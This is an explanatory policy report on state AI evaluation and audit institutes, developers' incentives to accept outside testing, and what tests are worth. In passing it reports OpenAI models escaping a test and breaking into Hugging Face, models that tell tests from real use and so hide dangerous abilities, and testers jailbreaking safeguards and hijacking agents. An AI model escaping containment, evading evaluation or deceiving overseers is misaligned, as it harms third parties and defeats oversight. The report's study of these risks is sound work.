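# Whether states should create AI evaluation and audit institutions

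## What is an AI evaluation or audit institution?

An AI evaluation institution is a standing body, outside the companies that build AI systems, that tests or audits those systems or oversees the people who do. Some are state bodies, and others are companies or nonprofits that work as private auditors. Most of their work concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and the few developers (also called labs) that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Britain and the United States created the first state bodies in 2023. Other governments have since had to decide whether to build their own, license others to do the work, or rely on what developers and foreign institutes report.

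### Tests, audits and their three steps

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. For example, an evaluator might ask a model several hundred virology questions and count the correct answers. An audit checks a developer's systems, security or practices against stated criteria and ends in a judgement. For example, if a developer has promised to guard its model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run a copy of the model), an auditor might inspect the locks and access logs and judge whether the developer has kept its promise. The two overlap, since an auditor may use evaluation results as evidence.

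The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) calls all of this work auditing and sorts it by what is being examined. In a governance audit, the auditor mostly reads documents about how the company identifies risks, who is responsible for them, and what the emergency plan is. Security audits cover computer, physical and information security. Model audits examine the model itself. They include benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw harmful output from the model, and studies of the model's effects on the people and institutions that use it.

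Stein and colleagues divide any evaluation or audit into three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. For a benchmark of dangerous chemistry knowledge, somebody first decides which questions would show that a model could help a poisoner, and writes them. Somebody then runs the model on those questions, which can take a lot of engineering, and records the answers. Finally, somebody decides whether a score of, say, 70% is alarming, whether more tests are necessary, and what the developer should change.

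Different parties can carry out these steps. According to Stein and colleagues, public bodies are heavily involved in every step in American aviation, while for the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence and the public body judges only the auditors. So the claim that a government "tests AI" is unclear unless one knows which steps it performs. An institute that reads a developer's own test report is judging evidence it did not choose, and the choice of evidence can determine the verdict. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks without a human prompting each step), gives the example of booking a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking exists may pass an agent that made a huge mistake along the way.

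### What the evaluator may see

Evaluators also differ in their access to the model. With black-box access, they see only its inputs and outputs. For example, a tester with an ordinary account might ask for help with a cyberattack, reword the request forty times and record how often the model complies.

Grey-box access also lets the tester see some of the model's internals. For example, the tester might see the probability that the model gave to each possible next word, and so notice that it almost didn't refuse a request.

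White-box access gives an evaluator the model's weights and internal workings. She can then retrain a copy on a few hundred examples to test whether a dangerous skill that the developer trained the model to withhold comes back.

The level of access affects the choice of institution, because some tests expose more than others. Stein and colleagues point out that black-box tests through a developer's ordinary interface need little sensitive information. But a thorough adversarial test of a highly capable model produces a list of flaws that is also a guide to misuse. A state may be content to let a private company run black-box tests but want people with security clearances to run thorough adversarial ones.

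### Where a state stands

It matters whether a state hosts a frontier developer. A host state has legal authority over a frontier developer because the developer is based there, and the United States is the main example. In a non-host state, such as Germany, people use or are affected by frontier models, but no frontier developer is based there. Germany's plan for an institute drew wider attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos, a model built by the American company Anthropic, to attack the German financial system (Wählisch 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*).

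The German worry is about a cross-border externality, which is a harm or benefit to people in another state that the deciding state does not take into account. If such an attack succeeded, German banks and their customers would bear losses that Washington did not have to consider when the model came out. But German users benefit from a safer model when the British institute finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, even though Germany paid nothing for the test. Using a benefit that others pay for without contributing is called free-riding.

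A developer can promise to hold back any model that fails a safety test, and a government can promise to enforce a rule requiring this. Either promise is a credible commitment if others believe it because breaking it would be impossible or would leave whoever made it worse off.

### The choices open to a state

The cheapest option for a state is to build nothing and rely on developers, who pay for their own tests, choose them, and decide what a bad result means. Developers may also bring in outsiders. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six American companies have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, under a voluntary accord with President Trump. Such an auditor still works on the client's terms. The Associated Press notes that the large AI companies can limit the access of the independent firms that evaluate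 them, and can dispense with their evaluations altogether.

A state can instead rely on another state's institute. Foreign taxpayers then pay for the testing, but the foreign government chooses the tests and decides whether to report a failed one, which it may not be free to do. The US government has a framework for testing frontier models before release but has kept the text secret. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), outsiders cannot tell whether the framework forbids sharing models with foreign governments.

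Most states have chosen an advisory institute. The state funds it, but the institute tests a model only if the developer agrees, so the two decide together what the test will cover. The American centre, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, works this way. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list includes no power to demand a model or stop a release. If a model fails a test, the institute can warn the developer and inform the government, but any further action has to come from someone else.

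A regulator with testing powers can test a model without the developer's consent. According to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a survey by the think tank CFG, the EU AI Office was the only one of the new institutes with such powers in 2024. The Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model and, from August 2026, can fine the developer. The law determines what this kind of regulator may test and what happens if a model fails. Public money usually funds such regulators, though Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees.

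Some members of the US Congress want a regulator of this type. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft SAFE AI Act that would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would require review by the National Security Agency. As MeriTalk reports in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could go ahead, so an understaffed agency could lose its veto by being slow. Both texts were still proposals in early December 2026.

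Under a system of licensed private auditors, the state decides who may audit and on what conditions, but leaves most of the testing to companies or nonprofits, which the developer typically pays. The sanctions in such proposals range from mild to severe. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that opt in. Only certified developers would be protected from tort liability (civil claims for damages) when customers misuse their models. The MONITOR Act, another of the American bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, also leaves testing to independent organisations, but would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without government approval.

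Finally, several states could found a body together. Members would share the cost and have to agree on the tests, and each would need to decide in advance whether a failed test would be binding in its own country. Nobody has yet built one for frontier models. CFG suggests a similar body for Europe, a "CERN for AI" named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It would assess risks and leave enforcement to the AI Office.

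A state can hold several of these arrangements at once, and the United States does.

### The institutions since 2023

Britain set up a task force on frontier models in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of its summit at Bletchley Park that November. The American institute goes back to an executive order that President Biden signed the same year. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent on creating and linking such institutes, and the International Network followed in November 2024. Its members had little in common as organisations. CFG contrasts Britain and the United States, which created new bodies, with Singapore and the EU, which gave the work to bodies that already had other jobs. CFG doubts that the EU's solution can work, because the AI Office had been planned around the AI Act and the Commission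 added the duties of a safety institute afterwards.

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. On 3 June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and revised its list of tasks, as reported in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. The new list included assessing adversaries' AI systems and defending American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and CAISI became CAISSI. Little else changed, and the six tasks that NIST now lists are nearly word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

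The International Network also dropped "safety" from its name, and since December 2025 it has been the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Germany, by contrast, kept both "safety" and "security". Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found an AI Safety and Security Institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) traces this decision to the commitment made in Seoul. The institute began work in Berlin on 31 August. At first it has only a "virtual" core made up of two existing agencies, one for information security and one for regulating networks, according to *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (Fame Systems, 2026).

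| Body | Origin | Place in government | Legal powers as of late 2026, unless dated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Task force of April 2023; an institute since November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None over developers; tests by agreement | CFG |
| CAISSI (United States) | Institute of 2023; renamed in 2025 and 2026 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | None over developers among its listed tasks; voluntary agreements | NIST |
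| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Enforces the AI Act; evaluates general-purpose models for systemic risk | CFG |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | No regulatory powers (2024) | CFG |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | 2022; later took on the role of a safety institute | Info-communications Media Development Authority | No regulatory powers (2024) | CFG |
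| German AI Safety and Security Institute | Decision of June 2026; at work since 31 August 2026 | Digital and interior ministries | Analyses capabilities and risks; much of its remit unsettled (September 2026) | Wählisch |

As far as the record to June 2026 shows, the American centre has no statute behind it. That month, a US House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

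But a testing body without legal powers may be part of a government that has many. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it gave agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers would voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it. An earlier draft set this early access at 90 days. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency were to lead the design and consult NIST. MeriTalk points out that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

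Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, which took them out of public access. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argues that these events amount to licensing. The Center is an advocacy organisation and a sharp critic of the administration, and it infers from the order of events that OpenAI complied with Anthropic's treatment in mind. But Hashim and colleagues also write that a formal licensing law would in effect codify the administration's current approach. If they are right, failing a test already has consequences in the United States, but the power to impose them lies with the White House and with the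 Commerce Department through its export controls. CAISSI takes part in the testing, as CNA notes in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, but has no listed authority over what happens next.

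## Why would AI developers accept outside evaluation?

Developers mostly accept outside evaluation by choice. No law required third-party evaluation in autumn 2026, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and the EU's AI Act only recommends it to large developers. So a developer that agrees to be evaluated presumably expects to gain more than it loses.

### What a developer gains and loses

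The most obvious gain is customers' trust. A bank that wants a model to answer questions about its customers' accounts can't easily check whether the model will leak account data. Every developer will say its model is safe, so the bank has more reason to trust a report from someone who earns nothing from the sale. Outside evaluation also lets a developer support its safety claims without publishing the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information would help criminals or competitors, so the company shows it to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions.

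Outsiders may also know things that the developer doesn't. OpenAI has let independent teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the teams examined whether the model could plan laboratory work, deceive its overseers or attack computer systems.

An outside evaluation might lower a developer's legal costs. Ball's proposal would protect certified developers from some lawsuits by statute. Even without such a statute, a developer could show a court that it hired competent testers and fixed what they found. This now matters in practice to OpenAI, which California sued in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But if testers find a flaw and the developer releases the model anyway, the testers' report will help the plaintiff.

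Developers may also hope that voluntary evaluation will make legislators less inclined to pass strict laws. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, notes that AI companies pitch outside evaluators as a way to advance the technology safely without slowing it down. If laws do pass, developers would rather follow one federal law than fifty state laws. According to CNBC (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company preferred a federal requirement for independent assessments but that California could set the rules in the meantime. Under a single federal rule, OpenAI could prepare one set of tests for the whole country.

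A mandatory test may also hurt a developer's rivals more than it hurts the developer. If testing a model costs $20 million, that is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Legislators have tried to prevent this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on frontier developers, tie their duties to annual revenue of $500 million or more. Lawfare notes that startups still deny that such exemptions spare them higher compliance costs.

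A developer has to weigh these gains against the risk of delay, leaks and damaging findings. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to test the company's Astra model before release. It cut down its plans to fit that schedule, then got only four days, NPR reports. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, testing often requires 20 business days or more. Waiting that long might have delayed Astra by three weeks, during which competitors could have won customers.

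Developers worry about leaks because an evaluator who sees how a company trains its models learns what competitors would want to know. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect trade secrets.

An evaluator may also find something bad. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then asked a contractor and two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to investigate, and their public report described in detail how it had happened. In its principles for assessors, OpenAI has since asked for time to fix problems before findings are published, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

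### Why silence can look bad

Refusing evaluation and keeping quiet may not help a developer with an unsafe model. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, separately argued that buyers can draw out information just by being suspicious.

Suppose there are three developers. A has the safest model, B's is middling, and C's is the least safe. Customers who knew this would pay A $90 million a year, B $60 million and C $30 million. Customers know these figures but not which developer is which. Each developer can have its model tested for free and can publish the result or hide it, but can't fake it.

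If nobody publishes, customers pay each developer the average, $60 million. A could earn $90 million by publishing, so it does. Customers then know that the two silent developers are B and C, so they pay each $45 million, the average of $60 million and $30 million. B could earn $60 million by publishing, so it does too. Customers can then work out that the only silent developer is C, which earns $30 million whether it publishes or not.

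The same thing happens with thirty developers, because the best developer that hasn't yet disclosed its test results always gains by disclosing them. If the AI market worked like this, a state would have little reason to require disclosure and would only have to punish developers who faked their results.

### Where the argument fails

Suppose testing costs each developer $20 million in fees, staff time and delay. A still gets tested, because the $70 million it would have left is more than it would earn by staying silent. But B would have $40 million left after a test and can earn $45 million if it stays silent alongside C. So B stays silent, and customers can't tell a middling model from a bad one. B would get tested only if the cost fell below $15 million.

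Customers also have to understand the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so a bank's purchasing department would be unlikely to make sense of it.

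Anthropic said the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which may well be true. But once developers have a legitimate reason to withhold information, customers can no longer assume the worst about what is withheld, and a developer with an unsafe model can give the same reason. METR reduced this problem by keeping the right to disclose whether its findings depended heavily on redacted information.

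The argument also fails when the people at risk aren't customers. Suppose A's model won't help anyone poison a reservoir and C's will. An advertising agency that uses a model to write slogans has no reason to pay more for A's. If all customers are like the agency, all three models are worth the same to them and A earns nothing by proving its model is safer. Hugging Face suffered a break-in because it happened to be a useful target, not because it had bought an unsafe model from OpenAI.

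Finally, customers usually learn about a test through a certifier, which has its own interests. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), the economist Alessandro Lizzeri asked what a certifier would reveal if it had no competitors and sellers had no other way to prove their quality. In the example, such a certifier could sell the same seal to all three developers and reveal nothing else. Customers would assume that a developer without the seal was C and pay it $30 million. A developer with the seal would get the average, $60 million. So each developer, even C, would pay up to $30 million for the seal. The certifier could collect nearly $90 million without helping customers tell the developers apart.

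Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But if customers don't know how strict each certifier is, a developer can go to the most lenient one. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. In the same report, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her they watch what they say about a developer because they hope to be invited again.

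### When a score becomes a target

In the example with three developers, safety is fixed. In practice, developers keep changing their models, and if a good score brings in customers, they will work to raise their scores.

Suppose a benchmark weights reasoning at 70% and safety at 30%, while a hospital's needs are the reverse. A model with 60 points out of 100 in both scores 60 on the benchmark and is worth 60 to the hospital. The developer has the resources to raise only one of the two by ten points. Improving safety would raise the score to 63 and the value to the hospital to 67, while improving reasoning would raise the score to 67 and the value to 63. A hospital that chooses models by their score therefore gives the developer an incentive to improve reasoning, and the score will then overstate the model's value to the hospital by four points, even though nobody has cheated.

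*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with this feature. Six developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. The simulation also includes an evaluator, a regulator, the media and four types of funder. Each model has a hidden level for each of six capabilities, such as coding, reasoning and safety, and each of 13 benchmarks weights these capabilities differently. Developers don't know the exact weights, but they learn from how their actions change their scores. High scores attract customers and funders, whose money pays for more research. Customers' satisfaction then depends on the model's true capabilities.

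In some runs, language models play the developers' strategy teams, the regulator and the funders, and decide each month what to spend or whether to intervene. In others, these decisions follow simple fixed rules. In one run with language models, a critical incident cut the leading developer's market share by 36 percentage points in a single round. The regulator commissioned an audit of the developer five rounds later.

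Dave and colleagues used the simulation to study whether secret tests help. Evaluators often keep some questions private (a "holdout") so that developers can't train their models on them. The researchers compared a market where every benchmark was public with one where every benchmark was private, and measured the gap between each benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark matched best. With language models in charge, secrecy shrank the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. In all ten runs, it widened the gap on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. With fixed rules instead of language models, secrecy shrank the gap on nine.

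Secrecy could backfire because the private questions measured a slightly different mix of skills. The clinical benchmark mostly measured knowledge, which developers had neglected because the benchmarks as a whole gave more credit for reasoning. The private version shifted some credit from knowledge to reasoning, where the models were strong, so scores rose but customers were no better off. When Dave and colleagues kept the mix the same and changed only whether the questions were secret, this effect disappeared.

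Manipulation explains less of this result than it may seem to. In the runs with fixed rules, well over 90% of the change came from the different scoring, and on most benchmarks secrecy had no detectable effect on the models themselves. Developers' pursuit of scores mattered earlier, when it made the models strong in some areas and weak in others.

A simulation like this can hold everything constant except secrecy, which nobody can do in the real market, so it can show that a sensible remedy might fail and under what conditions, but not how often it fails in practice. Dave and colleagues chose the benchmarks' proportions and estimated customers' needs themselves, and they didn't check whether any real benchmark's private questions shift credit this way. When they put a benchmark of specialist knowledge into the opening set, secrecy never widened the gap for clinical and legal reasoning in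 the fixed-rule runs. Their simulated market also has only one jurisdiction and no authority that must approve a model before release, so the results apply better to public leaderboards than to a regulator. They outline an experiment on whether audits can enforce voluntary safety promises, but haven't run it.

### The pledges of September 2026

Outside evaluation was already fairly common before autumn 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, then approved which private information it could publish. In September, developers promised much more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in an essay to embed independent evaluators in the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes these evaluators as people who work inside the developer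 with access comparable to an employee's, watch models develop during training and talk directly to staff. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

OpenAI's pledge looks a little like a response to Anthropic's, since silence would have been conspicuous, especially so soon after the break-in at Hugging Face. But a developer can make a pledge however badly it would do on a test. By the end of the month six companies had promised in the White House accord to work with an outside auditor, so the promise no longer set anyone apart. The pressure also seems to have come less from customers than from the incidents, politicians, and researchers who had left Anthropic and warned the public about the technology.

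Developers' contracts with evaluators are more informative than their pledges, because a contract requires a developer to decide what it will let an evaluator do. Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe the terms for two of those assessors.

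| Evaluator | Developer | Task | Terms as announced by early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess the company's risks | Six staff with employee-like access; can publish without approval, subject to redactions | NDTV |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological part of a risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish | NDTV |
| Faculty (part of Accenture) | Anthropic | Test models and their safeguards | At an early stage in October, with less access than METR | NDTV |
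| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models try to subvert human control | Six staff for four months | Apollo Research |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in one large training run | Open to METR's own priorities within that run | ITPro |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks from early December; can't publish results on internal-only models | Transluce |
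| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | ITPro |

By December, Anthropic had roughly kept its pledge with METR, though METR still had no access to model architecture or customer data. OpenAI had not kept Altman's pledge. Transluce states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but other sources make similar criticisms.) On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes is a minor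 outlet, but the complaint is consistent with the terms that the other evaluators published.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce expects to do a second assessment with broader access in early 2027, although it and OpenAI haven't settled the details. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing credible evaluators when nobody forced it to, but he also notes that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and leaves out Altman's much stronger promise.

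### Sincere or self-interested?

Anthropic asked for outside testing well before the summer's incidents. After the Paris summit of February 2025, it urged governments to help measure security risks, including through third-party evaluators. Amodei went further in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which, according to The Decoder, called for mandatory third-party tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for a government agency that could block or withdraw a model. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, the commentator Ojha points out that Amodei already made such arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, so he can't have invented them to protect a lead.

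A company that only wanted good publicity would have little reason to ask for an agency that could take its products off the market. But the agency would have the same power over Anthropic's competitors, and a developer that already has evaluators in its offices would find the tests easier to pass. Asking for a strict law also carries little risk while the president opposes one.

OpenAI has asked for rules too. OpenAI's Lehane told reporters that he had met a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, to support its plan for government-licensed evaluators. But the company's support for two California bills on AI auditors is weak evidence that it wants such rules. OpenAI formally endorsed the bills in September, on the day the governor signed them, CNBC reports. Anthropic had backed them in August, when its support could still affect the outcome.

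The two readings predict different behavior once evaluation starts to harm the developer's interests. Both companies first tried to control what evaluators could publish, as self-interested companies would. Anthropic then gave up any veto over METR's findings, though it later redacted much of the evidence behind them. OpenAI offered much less than Altman had promised. It also dismissed two employees who believe they were dismissed because of their contact with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. This evidence makes the sincere reading more plausible for Anthropic than for OpenAI, but it covers less than three months, and most of OpenAI's assessors haven't reported yet.

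Even a developer that sincerely wants outside evaluation has to worry about competitors. If it gives SecureBio 20 business days for testing and its rival allows four, the rival's model comes out first. A law that made both wait would remove this disadvantage, so a developer might want mandatory tests and still keep its voluntary ones short.

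## What does a state gain from its own institution?

If a law required every developer to wait for tests before releasing a model, somebody would have to run or check them, but that could be a private auditor or another country's institute. A state that builds its own institute has to pay for staff and may delay useful products. The tests produce information, which is useful only if it leads somebody to a better decision, such as holding back a dangerous model, repairing it, or warning the people it might harm.

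### What a test is worth

Suppose that releasing any model brings a country 10 units of benefit, and that 5% of models are dangerous and do 100 units of harm if released. A unit can stand for any fixed sum, such as £1 million. If developers release 1,000 models untested, the country gains 10,000 units from using them and loses 5,000 to the 50 dangerous ones. The average net benefit is 5 units per release.

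Now suppose a public body tests every model and blocks the ones that fail. Its test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, so it blocks 40 of the 50 dangerous models but also 95 of the 950 safe ones. The country avoids 4,000 units of harm and gives up the 1,350 units of benefit that the 135 blocked models would have brought. The average net benefit per model rises by 2.65 units to 7.65, before subtracting the cost of the institution.

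| Per 1,000 models | No test | Test catches 80% | Test catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe models released | 950 | 855 | 855 |
| Dangerous models released | 50 | 10 | 35 |
| Benefit (units) | 10,000 | 8,650 | 8,900 |
| Harm (units) | 5,000 | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| Average value per model | 5 | 7.65 | 5.4 |

The state gains only 0.4 units per model from the weaker test, because the body blocks as many safe models as before but stops only 15 dangerous ones. If the test caught fewer than about 21% of dangerous models, the state would do better to ignore it. At 20%, for example, 105 models would fail and only 10 of them would be dangerous, so releasing a failed model would bring 10 units of benefit and do about 9.5 units of harm on average.

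If nobody acts when a model fails, the state gains nothing from the test, however accurate it is. All 1,000 models are still released, and the average stays at 5.

Blocking a model is a crude response because the country loses the model's benefits. Suppose instead that the developer can repair every model that fails, and that each delay causes a loss of one unit. The total loss from the 135 failures then falls from 1,350 units to 135, and the gain from the better test rises from 2.65 to about 3.87.

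The result also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 1% were dangerous, a body that used the better test and blocked every model that failed it would block 99 safe models for every 8 dangerous ones, and the country would be 0.27 units per model worse off than with no test. Someone who thinks dangerous models are that rare can still favour blocking, but only if each dangerous model would do more than 100 units of harm.

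### How accurate real tests are

Nobody knows whether real tests are closer to 80% or 30%. Calculating the figure would require knowing how many dangerous models had passed, and no list of those models exists. The best evidence is what testers have found so far.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK institute wrote that its testers had broken the safeguards of every system they had tried, though the effort needed varied widely. An expert took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests) in one model, and more than seven hours in a model released six months later. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 22 models faced 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards. Only about one attempt in thirty produced harmful behaviour, but every model's safeguards failed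 at least once.

These results make a simple pass mark useless. If a model failed whenever somebody broke its safeguards, every model would fail. In the example, such a test would catch all 50 dangerous models but also block all 950 safe ones. A measurement like "seven hours" is more useful, but somebody has to decide how many hours are enough, and governments have mostly avoided doing so. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that most official texts that call for a test leave out the threshold, the benchmark and what counts as failure.

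A test may also measure the wrong thing. A model that answers virology questions well might still be of little help to an amateur whose cell cultures keep dying. Human uplift testing addresses this by comparing what people achieve with and without the model. This kind of test appears only twice in the provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected, in the EU's code of practice and in the UK institute's description of its own methods.

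Laboratory tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model that breaks into a simulated network may fail against a real one with security staff watching. But the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a large group of researchers under Yoshua Bengio, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release. Institutes also test in different ways. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic both submitted models to the UK institute but objected that its methods and those of its American counterpart weren't standardised.

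### Whether anyone acts on the results

Government testing has changed safeguards. In 2025, researchers at the American centre examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites for its user. They found security flaws that OpenAI's engineers at first thought nobody could exploit. CyberScoop reports that the researchers combined these flaws with a known trick for hijacking AI agents and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts. OpenAI reportedly fixed the flaws within one business day.

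The UK institute worked on a different risk, trying from May to August 2025 to get biological weapons advice out of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. VentureBeat reports that testers found seven universal exploits in the agent, and attributes much of this to the institute's unusually deep access, which included the agent's internal reasoning. OpenAI describes the testing as an ongoing collaboration not tied to any one launch. Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting its flaws as fixed but no obvious reason to invent them. The British work has also continued. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the documents published with GPT-5.6 and with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the UK institute found, and none that the American centre found.

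Releases that a government test changed are much harder to find. The obvious candidate is the American government's decision in June 2026 to put export controls on Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its head was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence, and attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and the former AI adviser David Sacks. The government may have been right to block the models, but if it would have done so without the test, it gained nothing from the test.

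So the record better supports the version of the example in which developers repair models than the one in which governments block them. Repair is also the more valuable response when it works, but it depends on developers' willingness, and they are presumably most willing when the repair costs them little. A company's willingness to fix a flaw that takes an engineer a day is weak evidence that it would abandon a model it had spent a year training if a test showed that it should.

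### When a pass does harm

A test can make a country less safe if people trust it too much. A bank that hears the government has tested a model may drop its own checks, and its developer may watch the model less closely after release.

Suppose that, because of this, each dangerous model that passes does 150 units of harm rather than 100. With the better test, only 10 dangerous models per 1,000 get through, so the gain falls from 2.65 to 2.15. With the weaker test, 35 get through and do 5,250 units of harm. The average value of a model is then 3.65, below the 5 units the country would have had without any test, so the weaker test is worth having only if people know that it is weak.

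The problem is worse when the public can't tell what an institute has tested. Schwab and colleagues point out that the UK institute tests the models that companies choose to submit. A customer could easily take its silence about a model as approval. An institute can reduce this risk by publishing what it looked for and how long it looked. According to Transformer, the administration stopped the American centre in June 2026 from publishing its model assessments, so the centre can't currently do this.

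### Expertise, independence and standards

A state institution also gives ministers advisers who test models every week and can explain what a new one means for hospitals or power stations. The UK institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. According to the publication Transformer, this gives the institute more influence across government than its American counterpart, even though neither has regulatory powers. The American centre has strong staff, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, but officials don't have to take their advice.

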